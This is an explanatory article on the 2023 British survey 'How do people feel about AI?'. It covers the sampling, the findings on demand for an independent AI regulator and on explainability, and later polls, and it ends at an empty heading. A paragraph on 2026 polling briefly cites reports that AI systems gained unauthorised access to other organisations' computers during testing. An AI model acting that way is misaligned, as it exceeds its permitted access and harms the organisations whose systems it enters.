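# The 2023 survey "How do people feel about AI?" and public demand for an independent AI regulator in Britain

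## What was the survey, and how was it carried out?

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain for *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). The survey covered which uses of artificial intelligence (AI) people had heard of, what they hoped and feared from each, and what rules they wanted. Writers on AI policy often cite it as evidence that most of the public wants an independent AI regulator, meaning a public body that oversees AI at arm's length from ministers and the companies it regulates.

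When the researchers asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 62% picked laws and regulations, a majority for rules of some kind. A separate question asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, and allowed up to two answers. An independent regulator was the most popular choice, though fewer than half of respondents (41%) picked it.

Fieldwork ran in November and December 2022, and the results came out in June 2023. The institutes ran a second survey in late 2024, this time across the whole United Kingdom. Modhvadia, a researcher on both projects, calls them wave one and wave two in the slides *How do people feel about AI?*

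### The institutes and the gap they saw

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to make data and AI work for people and society. The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In 2022 it had a public policy programme under Helen Margetts, who led the survey. UKRI, the state's main research funder, has since steered the institute towards national resilience, security and defence in its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. Survey methodologists at the London School of Economics also contributed substantially to the work. The Turing Institute, one of the survey's two publishers, funded it together with the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body. The full dataset and analysis scripts are public, so anyone can check the figures.

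Earlier polls had mostly covered AI in general, or a few prominent uses such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. Modhvadia recalls that they tended to offer a simple choice between helpful and harmful. Opinions about AI in general are hard to interpret because few people can say what AI is. In a 2017 survey for the Royal Society, 10% of respondents said they could give a full explanation of it, as did 13% in a 2022 government tracker.

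Few large surveys had asked about AI regulation. One that did, a 2019 government survey, found that 33% favoured an independent AI regulator and 22% a government one. There was even less evidence on explainability, which is how far people affected by an AI system's decision can find out the reasons for it. Much of what researchers knew about explainability came from citizens' juries, small groups of people who hear evidence and deliberate.

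### How Kantar found 4,010 people

The research company Kantar drew the sample from Public Voice, its random probability panel. Kantar selects people at random to join this standing group of survey participants, whereas ordinary online panels take volunteers. Pew Research Center's *Freedom, Elections, Voice* (2021), a study that used the same panel, reports that interviewers recruited some members on the doorstep and others answered a letter.

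The survey avoided an open panel because anyone can join one, and those who do are people who are online, have time to spare and don't mind questionnaires. A pollster can adjust such a group to match the population's ages and regions, but its members may still differ from the public in temperament. This is a serious worry for a survey about technology. Comfort with technology was the only trait tested in wave one that went with a more favourable view of every use of AI, so a sample with too many people who had it would have made Britain look keener on AI than it was.

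Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) explains that only people living at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's master list can join the Public Voice panel. Verian, which now runs the panel, concedes that this method is relatively expensive but argues that it ordinarily produces better samples and better data. Verian is assessing its own product, but its reasoning is sound.

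At the time of wave one, the panel had 24,673 active members aged 18 or over in Great Britain. Kantar stratified them (sorted them into groups) by sex and age, highest qualification, and region. It then took a systematic random sample, which normally means starting at a random point in the sorted list and picking people at a fixed interval. This keeps each group close to its proper share of the invitations. The questionnaire went out first to 500 members as a soft launch, then to the rest of the main sample, and last to a reserve.

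The survey was completed by 4,012 people who passed the quality checks. The researchers removed two of them, a 16-year-old and the only participant to give their sex as "other", who would have needed a very large statistical weight. Of the remaining 4,010, 252 (253 in an appendix table) answered by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk. The rest answered online.

Weighting means counting some answers more and others less so that the sample matches the population. In wave one, the 283 people with no qualifications count as 443, the 318 people aged 75 and over as 431, and the 341 people aged 18 to 24 as 408, while the 1,562 graduates count as 1,407. Without weighting, the results would lean towards graduates and people aged between 25 and 64. In *Attitudes to AI*, a note for people who reuse the data, Data Resources Training Network asks them to weight every analysis.

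Many people who are randomly invited to join a survey panel do not take part. Jessop and Williams (2021), in *Comparing face-to-face & online recruitment approaches*, tracked participation in a Public Voice survey in spring 2020. Of the adults eligible for face-to-face recruitment, 36% took part in the recruitment interview, 81% of those joined the panel, and 45% of the joiners completed the later survey, which amounts to 13% of the eligible adults. The equivalent figure for postal recruitment was 4%. In the Pew Research Center study a year later, 60.9% of the invited panel members responded, but the rate was 5.1% when Pew included everyone lost at earlier stages.

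The institutes' main report doesn't give wave one's response rate or design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase statistical uncertainty. It cites a separate technical report by Kantar for the full method. Figures from the other two surveys are only a guide, but they suggest that most people Kantar first approached never reached the questionnaire.

This matters if the missing people think differently. Jessop and Williams found that postal recruits used the internet more, were better off and were more engaged in politics than people interviewers had recruited in person. Kantar weights the postal recruits to resemble the others, which cut the typical gap between the two groups' answers from 2.2 percentage points to 1.3. The sample probably still leans towards people who use the internet more and are more engaged in politics, but this bias would have to be very large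 to overturn the main results of wave one.

The textbook formula gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way for a figure of 41% among 4,010 people, but weighting widens it. Pew quoted a margin of 3 points for 2,097 respondents, where the same formula gives a little over 2. If wave one lost precision at the same rate, its margin would be just over 2 points, which still leaves 62% well above half and 41% well below it.

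### What the respondents saw

The questionnaire began by defining AI as the use of computers and digital technology for complex tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence", typically by analysing large amounts of data and sometimes without human direction. Respondents then answered some questions about new technology in general and their confidence with computers, followed by questions about particular uses of AI, each with a short description of how it works.

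The survey covered 17 uses of AI, from everyday ones (unlocking a phone with one's face, robotic vacuum cleaners, smart speakers, targeted advertising) to job applications, loans, border control and autonomous weapons. Answering questions on all 17 would have been too tiring, so the researchers gave each person nine, which took an average of 20 minutes. Everyone was asked about phone unlocking, one of the two other uses of facial recognition, one use from each of five pairs (such as assessing cancer risk or assessing the risk that a borrower will not repay), and two of the four uses of robots. The results for each use other than phone unlocking therefore come from about 2,000 people, not all 4,010.

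For each use of AI, the researchers asked separately how beneficial it would be and how concerned the respondent was, so a person could report both high benefit and high concern. Respondents could then tick as many items as they liked from lists of specific benefits and concerns.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Most chosen benefit | Most chosen concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 34% | Earlier detection (82%) | Doctors relying on it too heavily (56%) |
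| Driverless cars | 92% | Easier travel for disabled people and others who have difficulty driving (63%) | Unreliable technology (62%) |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 19% | Faster and easier decisions (43%) | Less able than an official to allow for individual circumstances (55%) |

88% of respondents thought the cancer tool was beneficial, while 72% were concerned about driverless cars. A single question about "AI" would have hidden this difference. Familiarity doesn't explain it, since almost everyone had heard of driverless cars but only a third had heard of the cancer tool. Perceived benefit outweighed concern for ten of the 17 uses, and the reverse was true for five.

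Welfare eligibility was one of the two uses for which respondents were as likely to express concern as to see a benefit; Modhvadia puts the share who were concerned at 44%. Four in five respondents had not heard of this use before, so they were judging it from a description they had just read, which said that many claims go forward only after a computer has marked them as eligible. Different wording might have led to different answers.

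All respondents answered the general questions on governance, regulation and explainability, which came after the questions on particular uses of AI. By then they had worked through nine sets of possible concerns, many of which included the worry that nobody would know who was responsible for a mistake. This order is a good way to get considered answers, but it may also have made rules more attractive to respondents than if they had been asked about regulation first. The published analysis does not test for this.

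### Choices, approval and pluralities

Survey figures about regulation depend heavily on the type of question asked. A choice question asks people to pick from a list of competing answers, sometimes with a limit on how many. An approval question asks whether people support or value a single proposal, such as "Should Britain set up an independent AI regulator?" Approval questions can easily produce higher figures, because people can agree without giving up another answer.

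Wave one had no question on whether people approved of an independent regulator. Its two best-known figures come from questions that had people choose from a list, with different rules for each. The question about what would make people more comfortable with AI let them tick as many of the seven listed measures as they wished, and 62% ticked laws and regulations. The full wording of that option, given in the survey's press release, Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’ to guide the use* (2023), covered both bans on certain uses and rules to guide all uses, so people who ticked it may have wanted either. The press release also describes the result as "support" for laws and regulations, which goes slightly further than people saying that such laws would make them more comfortable.

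The question about responsibility was stricter, allowing respondents to pick at most two of seven candidates. An independent regulator was the most common choice, at 41%, but this figure cannot be read as the share of people who want one. Someone who would welcome a regulator, but who thinks the government and the developers should answer for safety first, would have used both picks on them. For the same reason, the other 59% cannot be counted as opponents. The option also said only "an independent regulator", without describing its powers or form.

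### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

The sample has nobody from Northern Ireland, so the results describe Great Britain, not the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland has less than 3% of the UK's population, so leaving it out could hardly have changed a national percentage, but wave one provides no evidence about opinion there.

The survey's coverage of ethnic minorities is a larger gap. The respondents included 261 Asian and 90 Black people, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute judged too few for robust estimates by group. The split questionnaire reduced the numbers further, as Modhvadia later acknowledged. Only half the sample answered questions on most uses of AI, so about 45 Black respondents would have answered on police facial recognition, and a percentage based on 45 people has a margin of error of about 15 points. The researchers also accept that they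 may have missed people who are cut off from digital life, have little free time, or would have needed extra help to take part. The telephone interviews reduce the first problem but don't remove it.

The researchers asked about 17 uses of AI separately because attitudes to them differ so much, but they asked about regulation for AI as a whole. This also limits what the survey can show about demand for a regulator, because nobody can tell from the answers whether a person who wanted laws had in mind autonomous weapons, targeted advertising, or everything on the list. The institutes recommended that later research ask about regulating specific technologies.

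Fieldwork began two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought text-generating AI to a mass public. None of the 17 uses in the survey was a general-purpose system of that kind; the nearest were smart speakers and healthcare chatbots. Tarran (2023), in *How do people feel about AI?*, written for a Royal Statistical Society site, saw an advantage in this because the results give a baseline for measuring later shifts in attitudes. Such a comparison became possible in November 2024, when the research organisation NatCen carried out the fieldwork for wave two, described in its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*.

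## What did people say about a regulator and about explanations?

After nine sets of questions about particular uses of AI, the researchers asked more general ones: what would make people more comfortable with AI, who should be most responsible for its safe use, and whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate. Each question had different rules for answering, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

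### What would make people more comfortable with AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute asked which of seven measures, if any, "would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used". Respondents could tick as many as they liked.

| Measure | Ticked by |
|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 62% |
| Clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision | 59% |
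| Keeping personal information safe and secure | 56% |
| Clear explanations of how AI works | 54% |
| Monitoring to check for discrimination | 53% |
| More human involvement | 44% |
| Approval by a government regulator | 38% |

Laws were the most popular measure, but not by much. The seven percentages add up to 366, so the average respondent ticked between three and four measures, and five of the seven reached a majority. Laws would reassure most people, as would a right to appeal. Respondents didn't have to rank the measures or choose between them, so the results don't show which they would pick if they could have only one.

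An unticked box is also weak evidence that someone opposed that option. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008), in *Does "Yes or No" on the Telephone Mean the Same …?*, describe experiments in which people endorsed significantly more options when they had to answer yes or no to each one than when they ticked items on a list. Concerned about this difference, Pew Research Center (2019) ran its own randomised comparison of the two formats with 4,581 American adults. If the pattern holds for AI policy, a yes-or-no question about laws would have produced a figure above 62%.

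The 62% figure combines people who would ban certain uses of AI with people who want rules for all uses, because a single survey option covered both.

The only measure that mentioned a regulator came last, at 38%. That figure is a poor guide to demand for an independent body, because the measure specified a government regulator and offered its approval, which some people may think is worth little. The survey does show that wanting laws differs from wanting a regulator's approval, since at least 24% of respondents must have ticked laws but not government approval.

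### Who should be responsible for safety

The researchers then asked, "Who do you think should be most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely?" Respondents could choose up to two of seven options. The most common choice was an independent regulator (41%), followed by the companies developing the technology (26%), an independent oversight committee with citizen involvement (24%), international standards bodies (23%), scientists and researchers (21%), the government (20%) and the organisations using the AI (16%).

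The regulator was 15 points ahead of the next option and twice as popular as the government. The pattern was much the same whether or not people felt well informed about new technologies, but varied a great deal with age.

| Age | Independent regulator | Companies developing the AI | Independent oversight committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 25% | 43% | 17% |
| 25–34 | 34% | 36% | 18% |
| 35–44 | 36% | 29% | 21% |
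| 45–54 | 46% | 24% | 27% |
| 55–64 | 49% | 18% | 29% |
| 65–74 | 52% | 15% | 34% |
| 75 and over | 38% | 19% | 23% |

Support for a regulator rose from 25% in the youngest group to 52% among people aged 65 to 74, then dropped among the over-75s, who were more likely than any younger group to choose scientists (29%) or international standards bodies (28%). Among everyone over 55, 17% chose the companies developing the AI. With 513 respondents aged 65 to 74, the 52% has a margin of error of at least 4 points, so even that group may not have had a true majority, but the gap between 25% and 52% is far too wide to be chance.

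The institutes suggest that young people chose the companies because young people have more experience of technology and its harms, and so demand more of developers. This is plausible, but respondents did not give their reasons. The word "responsible" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a duty to make a product safe or to the power to check that others have done so. A 20-year-old who thinks a company should answer for its own product may still expect a regulator to step in when the company doesn't.

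People who chose the companies did not necessarily trust them, and the public as a whole was wary of private developers. The researchers described two cases in which an outside organisation is asked to build a tool. In one, the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, wants a tool for assessing welfare claims, and in the other, hospitals want a tool for predicting cancer risk. For the welfare tool, 66% were somewhat or very concerned about private companies producing it, compared with 51% for another government body, 46% for not-for-profit organisations and 42% for universities or academic researchers. For the cancer tool, the figures were 61% for private companies and 44% for a government body.

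Some of this concern must be about the tools themselves, because 42% worried about a welfare tool even when academics were to build it. The 24-point difference between companies and universities better measures distrust of companies in particular. That distrust is a reason to want an outside check on developers, although the researchers didn't ask whether a regulator would ease the concern.

### Do most people want an independent regulator?

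Wave one doesn't show that they do. Fewer than half of respondents chose an independent regulator, and sampling error can't close the gap. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.41 and n = 4,010, this comes to 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a range from 39.5% to 42.5%.

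Weighting makes the true range wider. According to Pew Research Center's *2022 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2022), researchers commonly approximate the design effect as 1 plus the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so the design effect would have to be about 35 to widen the margin from 1.5 points to the 9 needed to reach 50%. The 4,010 respondents would then be only as informative as a simple random sample of 115 people. The margin that Pew Research Center quoted for its own survey on the same panel implies a design effect of about 2.

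A better defence of the "most people" claim is that respondents could give only two answers, which could have hidden support for a regulator. The shares for the seven candidates add up to 171%, and about 3% of respondents gave an answer outside the list, so roughly three-quarters must have given two answers. The 41% who chose a regulator excludes any of them who would have ranked it third, so it is best read as a minimum.

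The oversight committee, which 24% chose, would also be an independent body. The share of respondents who wanted either the committee or the regulator to be most responsible is between 41%, if everyone who chose the committee also chose the regulator, and 65%, if nobody chose both. The report doesn't give the overlap, so a majority may have wanted independent oversight in this broader sense. Among 18–24-year-olds, a majority is impossible because the two shares add up to only 42%.

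The question also did not mention creating a new regulator. Britain already had independent regulators with some responsibility for AI, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection. Respondents who chose "an independent regulator" could have been thinking of an existing body, a new one for AI alone, or no particular arrangement.

The institutes describe these results inconsistently. In the executive summary, they accurately call the regulator the most common choice, "with 41% in favour", though "in favour" sounds like the result of a yes-or-no question. They go further in the conclusion, where they find a "strong desire among the public for independent regulation", and in a guide for policymakers at the front of the report, where they promise evidence of a "widely shared expectation". These phrases combine two findings. A majority ticked laws and regulations,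 an option that didn't mention independence, and a plurality (the largest share, but less than half) chose an independent regulator. The word "strong" goes beyond both findings, since neither question measured how strongly anyone felt.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release was more cautious. It opened with the finding on laws and did not mention the regulator result. In it, Helen Margetts, who led the survey, spoke of "clear support for the regulation of AI", which is a reasonable summary of the 62%.

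The institutes' recommendation is more modest than the "strong desire" in their conclusion. They write that policymakers "should consider the establishment of an independent regulatory body" and should make sure that people can seek redress when AI systems fail or make mistakes. A 15-point lead over every other candidate is reason enough to consider the idea. The survey supports the call for redress more firmly, with 59% selecting appeal procedures. Neither result can show whether one AI regulator would work better than several existing ones.

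### Explanations and accuracy

Before the question on explainability, the researchers told respondents that many AI systems aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human could, but that explaining how a system reached its decision may not always be possible. Respondents then chose the one statement out of four that came closest to their own opinion:

- 10% said that making the most accurate decision matters more than explaining it.
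- 26% wanted an explanation in some circumstances, even if that makes the AI decision less accurate.
- 22% wanted an explanation always, even if that makes all AI decisions less accurate.
- 31% wanted humans, never computers, to decide, and to be able to give their reasons to whoever is affected.

About one in ten people chose none of the four answers. The institutes conclude that the public values explainability over accuracy, but whether a majority does depends on which answers are counted as favouring explainability.

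| Claim | Answers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations should sometimes or always come first, or humans should decide | Sometimes, always, humans | 79% |
| Every decision should come with an explanation | Always, humans | 53% |
| AI can decide, but should sometimes or always explain at a cost in accuracy | Sometimes, always | 48% |
| Some decisions can go unexplained | Accuracy, sometimes | 36% |

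For wave two, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute added the "always" and "humans" answers and reported the total as the share who think an explanation should always accompany a decision. The same sum for wave one gives 53%. With a design effect like Pew's, the lower end of the range around that figure would be only just above half.

Any figure above 48% depends on the statement about humans, which covers both who should decide and whether the person affected can get an explanation. A respondent whose only objection is to a computer deciding would choose it without caring much about explanations. Both statements in favour of AI explaining its decisions mention a loss of accuracy, and the one in favour of it always doing so applies that loss to all AI decisions. The statement about humans includes an explanation but mentions no loss, although the introduction had said that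 AI is often meant to be more accurate than people. Its 31% therefore can't show how much accuracy anyone would give up for an explanation.

Answers also varied by age. People aged 18 to 44 most often wanted an explanation in some circumstances, while those aged 45 and over most often said that humans should always make the decisions. About a fifth of people under 35 chose that answer, compared with more than 40% of those aged 65 and over. Older people's preference for explanations is therefore largely a preference for human decision-makers.

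The 10% for accuracy looks odd beside research that asked people about the trade-off more directly. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors chose between a system that was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation, one that was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one that was more accurate than the expert and gave none.

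For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system, and 33 did so for matching donated kidneys to patients. One group said of the kidney case, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." For recruitment, 20 jurors preferred the middle option. In the criminal justice case, 15 jurors chose the fully explained system, making it the most popular, and eight chose the most accurate one.

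The institutes cite this study as evidence that people prioritise explainability over accuracy, but this omits the medical half of the result. The study had only 36 volunteers, and the organisers set the accuracy levels to create clear choices, so the exact votes would not apply to real systems. The difference between medicine and criminal justice is still hard to dismiss.

It may also be much of the reason that only 10% chose "accuracy is more important" in wave one, where one answer had to cover all AI. A juror who wanted accuracy for strokes and explanations in criminal justice could not honestly have chosen that answer. Such a juror would naturally have chosen an explanation "in some circumstances", and some of the 26% who did may put accuracy first in most cases.

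Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found a similar tension in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. A British sample of 246 people rated the importance of understanding an AI's decisions at 3.68 out of 5 on average, even assuming that the AI performed accurately. But when 1,344 Americans had to place a slider between an accurate system that explained nothing and an explainable one that was never right, they leaned towards accuracy on average, slightly more so when the stakes were high. The ends of the scale were not equally attractive, because a system that is "not at all accurate" is useless however explainable it is. The researchers also accept that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have added to its appeal.

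Answers in wave one also suggest that people's desire for explanations depends on what the AI is used for. Among respondents who considered AI for job applications, 52% ticked the worry that it would be harder to understand how decisions were reached, compared with 32% for cancer scans. Ticking a worry doesn't mean someone would give up accuracy to remove it, but people probably want explanations more in hiring than in reading scans, a difference hidden by a general measure of demand.

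## Do later surveys find the same demand?

Later surveys have also found wide support for rules on AI. In wave two, 58% of respondents chose an independent regulator, compared with 41% in wave one. However, respondents could probably choose more answers in wave two, so the figures don't show that demand grew by 17 points.

NatCen carried out wave two on its own random probability panel. It invited 5,650 members, and 3,513 of them (62%) took part between 25 October and 24 November 2024, 222 by telephone and the rest online. The survey covered eight uses of AI. Six were repeated from wave one, and the two new ones were mental health chatbots and large language models (the systems behind general chatbots such as ChatGPT). This time everyone answered questions on every use.

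The institutes also tried to cover groups that were thinly represented in wave one. They compared nine survey providers, then recruited extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds. The final sample had 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people. The target for each ethnic group was 380, which could not be met for Black respondents because NatCen's panel had only 353 Black members. Weighting then brought each group back to its share of the population.

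Only 73 respondents were aged 18 to 24, compared with 341 in wave one, so a figure near 50% for that group has a margin of error of at least 11 points. If the group makes up about a tenth of adults, as it did in wave one's weighted sample, each of the 73 counts as roughly five respondents in the national results.

### What wave two found

| Answer | Wave one | Wave two |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations would make me more comfortable | 62% | 72% |
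| Procedures for appealing to a human would make me more comfortable | 59% | 65% |
| An independent regulator should be most responsible for safe use | 41% | 58% |
| The companies developing AI should be most responsible | 26% | 58% |
| An explanation should always come with a decision, or humans should decide | 53% | 62% |
| Accuracy matters more than an explanation | 10% | 8% |

In wave two, 61% also said they would be more comfortable with specific information on how an AI system had made a decision about them. The similar option in wave one covered only explanations of how AI works in general.

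The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute also asked a new question about how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, to have the power to stop the use of a harmful product, monitor risks, develop safety standards and obtain safety information from developers. The power to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm was important to 88% of respondents. This was an approval question, and the only alternative it mentioned was leaving matters to companies alone. It also grouped the government with independent regulators, so the 88% is not evidence that people want a body independent of ministers.

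The share of people who wanted an explanation every time or a human decision rose by nine points between wave one and wave two. The institutes describe this as "little change", but they present a slightly larger rise in the share who ticked laws as a rise in demand. Six of the nine points came from people who wanted humans to make the decisions (31% in wave one, 37% in wave two). NatCen's summary of wave two gives 31% for this answer, which is the wave one figure.

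### Is the rise from 41% to 58% real?

Wave one let respondents choose up to two answers to the question about responsibility. The wave two report doesn't mention this limit, and its figures suggest that the institutes removed it.

If respondents could choose at most two options, the shares for all the options couldn't add up to more than 200%. In wave two, the shares for the regulator and the companies developing AI add up to 116%. The report breaks down some of the other answers by nation, and these figures imply UK-wide shares of about 35% for international standards bodies and 31% for an oversight committee with citizen involvement. The four shares total about 182%, which would leave about 18 points for scientists, the government and the organisations using AI. Those three totalled 57 points in wave one, and 37% of respondents in Wales chose scientists in wave two. A limit of two is therefore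 very unlikely, although this is an inference from the published percentages.

If the last three options kept exactly the shares they had in wave one, the wave two total would be 239%, or about 2.4 answers per person, compared with 1.7 in wave one. The regulator would account for 24% of all answers, the same proportion as in wave one, so the whole rise from 41% to 58% could come from people giving more answers.

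The regulator also lost its lead over the companies developing AI, which fell from 15 points in wave one to zero in wave two. The companies may have been a common third choice that the old limit prevented people from selecting, or the arrival of ChatGPT may have led more people to hold developers responsible. The published percentages fit either explanation.

The 58% is still useful as a finding about late 2024. Sampling error is far too small to bring it below half, so most people in the UK picked an independent regulator when they could apparently pick other bodies too. The institutes go slightly further in their executive summary, where they say that 58% believe "both" a regulator and AI companies should be responsible. But 58% chose each of them, and the share who chose both could be anywhere from 16% to 58%.

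### Did more people want laws?

The rise from 62% to 72% for laws and regulations is better evidence of change, because respondents could select as many measures as they liked in both waves. For two samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points before accounting for weighting. Even if weighting doubled that margin, chance would not explain a 10-point rise.

Northern Ireland is too small for its inclusion to explain the rise, but the two samples differed in other ways. They came from different panels, and the two groups of respondents had just considered different uses of AI. The institutes warn that comparisons between the waves are "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time".

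People in wave two may also have been more willing to tick boxes in general. For example, the share who thought that AI would speed up decisions on welfare claims rose from 43% to 52%, although views on how beneficial each use would be were mostly stable. More ticking in general would inflate the figure for laws too. But concern, which people rated separately rather than by ticking a list, also rose, from 44% to 59% for AI in welfare decisions. Demand for laws therefore probably did rise, but perhaps by less than 10 points.

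The wave two data suggest a larger rise in the appeal of a regulator's approval. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) analysed them in *Artificial intelligence*, for British Social Attitudes, NatCen's long-running series on public opinion. They compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. In all four groups, between 54% and 58% said they would be more comfortable if a government regulator had deemed the AI acceptable, compared with 38% of the whole public in wave one. Respondents could again tick any number of measures, so a change in the limit can't explain the rise. However, this measure was approval by a government regulator, not an independent one.

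Sippy and colleagues had expected politics to matter more than it did.

| Would make me more comfortable | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Approval by a government regulator | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

The researchers cite American work in which conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose regulating it. In Britain, at least two-thirds of every group chose laws. The small gaps between left and right, and the gap between libertarians and authoritarians on laws, remained after they controlled for age, education, ethnicity, income and digital skills. Income and digital skills were more closely related to the answers than politics was.

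The analysis can't show whether left and right want the same laws, because the option still combined bans with general rules. People on the right were clearly more favourable to facial recognition in policing and to AI in welfare decisions, so the two sides might well disagree about what a law should ban.

### The 89% poll

The highest figure for independent regulation comes from a poll that the Ada Lovelace Institute published in December 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes it as nationally representative polling of 1,928 UK adults, entirely about the regulation of AI. Parker, who works for the institute, doesn't name the polling company or say how it found respondents, so the sample's quality is hard to compare with that of the two earlier waves.

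Accounts of the main result differ. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% support an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Parker writes that 89% think it important "that AI is regulated independently", with only 1% answering "not at all" important. Someone can think independent regulation is important and still be content with the regulators Britain already has, so the second claim doesn't imply the first.

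In either version this is an approval question, and the alternative was unpopular. *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) reported the finding as a preference for independent regulation over letting private companies regulate themselves. About half of the respondents (51%) said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and most of that group would probably not have called independent regulation unimportant.

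The poll is more informative where its questions mentioned a trade-off. Eighty-nine percent said nothing should be rolled out until it is proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters wanted limits or bans on some uses of AI for ethical or social reasons, even where those uses would help the economy. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if this meant lighter rules. That low figure matters because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them.

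A year earlier, a different question format had produced a much closer result on speed in ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), a survey from an American think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology. In that survey, 43% wanted to move responsibly at the expense of speed and 39% wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier. Respondents had to weigh safety against a stated benefit of going faster, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute's statement gave only the case for safety, though it mentioned delay. The 89% probably overstates how many people would put safety first in a real dispute over a delay.

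ITIF also found that 56% thought policymakers should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. This is the clearest result against rapid legislation in any of these polls, but the question is as one-sided as the one that produced the 89% figure, because it presents caution as a way to avoid something few people want. In the same survey, 76% wanted clear labels on AI-generated content immediately, and 70% wanted AI companies to be legally accountable for harm. Many respondents must therefore have wanted both caution about new laws and particular new rules.

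### How the type of question changes the total

The figures for a regulator rise as the questions become easier to say yes to.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute cited a 2019 government survey in which 33% favoured an independent regulator and 22% favoured a government one, so a total of 55% favoured one or the other.

Campaigners' polls have usually asked whether people support a single proposal. *2025 Poll Results* (2025), from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, reports that 74% supported making the AI Safety Institute a regulator and 71% supported a licensing system. YouGov ran that poll and also surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025 for *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026). In the later survey, 78% wanted the AI Security Institute (the same body under its new name) "or similar" to have real powers to make AI systems safe.

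Diffusion, which published Stone's report, lists that result under the heading "independent regulator". The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the 78% who would give it powers were not necessarily asking for a regulator independent of ministers.

| Survey | Fieldwork or publication | What respondents did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government survey | 2019 | Chose a type of regulator | 33% independent |
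| Wave one | 2022 | Chose up to two bodies | 41% independent |
| Wave two | 2024 | Chose bodies, apparently without a limit of two | 58% independent |
| ControlAI | 2025 | Supported or opposed a proposal | 74% for making a government institute a regulator |
| Stone | 2025 | Gave a view on a proposal | 78% for giving that institute or a similar body powers |
| Parker | 2025 | Rated importance | 89% for independent regulation |

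The table doesn't establish a steep rise in demand over six years, because the easier questions also came later. In wave two, the same people answered both kinds of question in the same month. Of them, 58% chose an independent regulator as most responsible, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop harmful products. The two questions also differ in substance, but since a 30-point gap can appear within one sample, a similar gap between two polls is weak evidence that demand changed.

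Answers to the two most similar questions also show almost no change. In the December 2025 poll, 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools, compared with 88% in wave two. Support was already so high that it could not have risen much.

### Surveys in 2026

In 2026, after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov asked the British public which rules should prevent such incidents. Of those asked, 64% supported legal liability for companies, 61% stricter government regulation of testing, 42% independent audits before release, and 24% self-regulation. Respondents clearly preferred enforcement from outside the industry. They did not favour independent bodies over the government, although an auditor who checks a product before release does a narrower job than a regulator.

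YouGov also asked who bears the most responsibility for such an incident, and 56% named the company that built and deployed the system, while only 8% named government or regulatory bodies. In wave two, a regulator was as popular as the companies, but the institutes had asked who should ensure that AI is safe, whereas YouGov asked who was to blame for something that had already gone wrong. The difference in results supports the suspicion that some people who named companies in the institutes' surveys were thinking of who should answer for harm.

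After wave one, the institutes recommended asking people about regulating particular uses of AI, and health care is one of the few areas where researchers have done so. The Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combines national polling with deliberation by members of the public from across the UK. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, people saw large potential benefits but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption.

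The emphasis on accuracy agrees with what the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry concluded about medicine. It doesn't contradict the wave two result, in which 8% put accuracy first, because the Health Foundation's research compared accuracy with speed, whereas wave two compared it with explanations and covered AI decisions of every kind.

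## How has the survey been used in UK and EU debates on regulation?

The survey's first wave came out ten weeks after the UK government announced that it would not create an AI regulator. It has few clear citations, and most come from the Ada Lovelace Institute itself. In Parliament, supporters of an AI law have preferred to cite the higher figures from later surveys.

### The government's case against a new regulator

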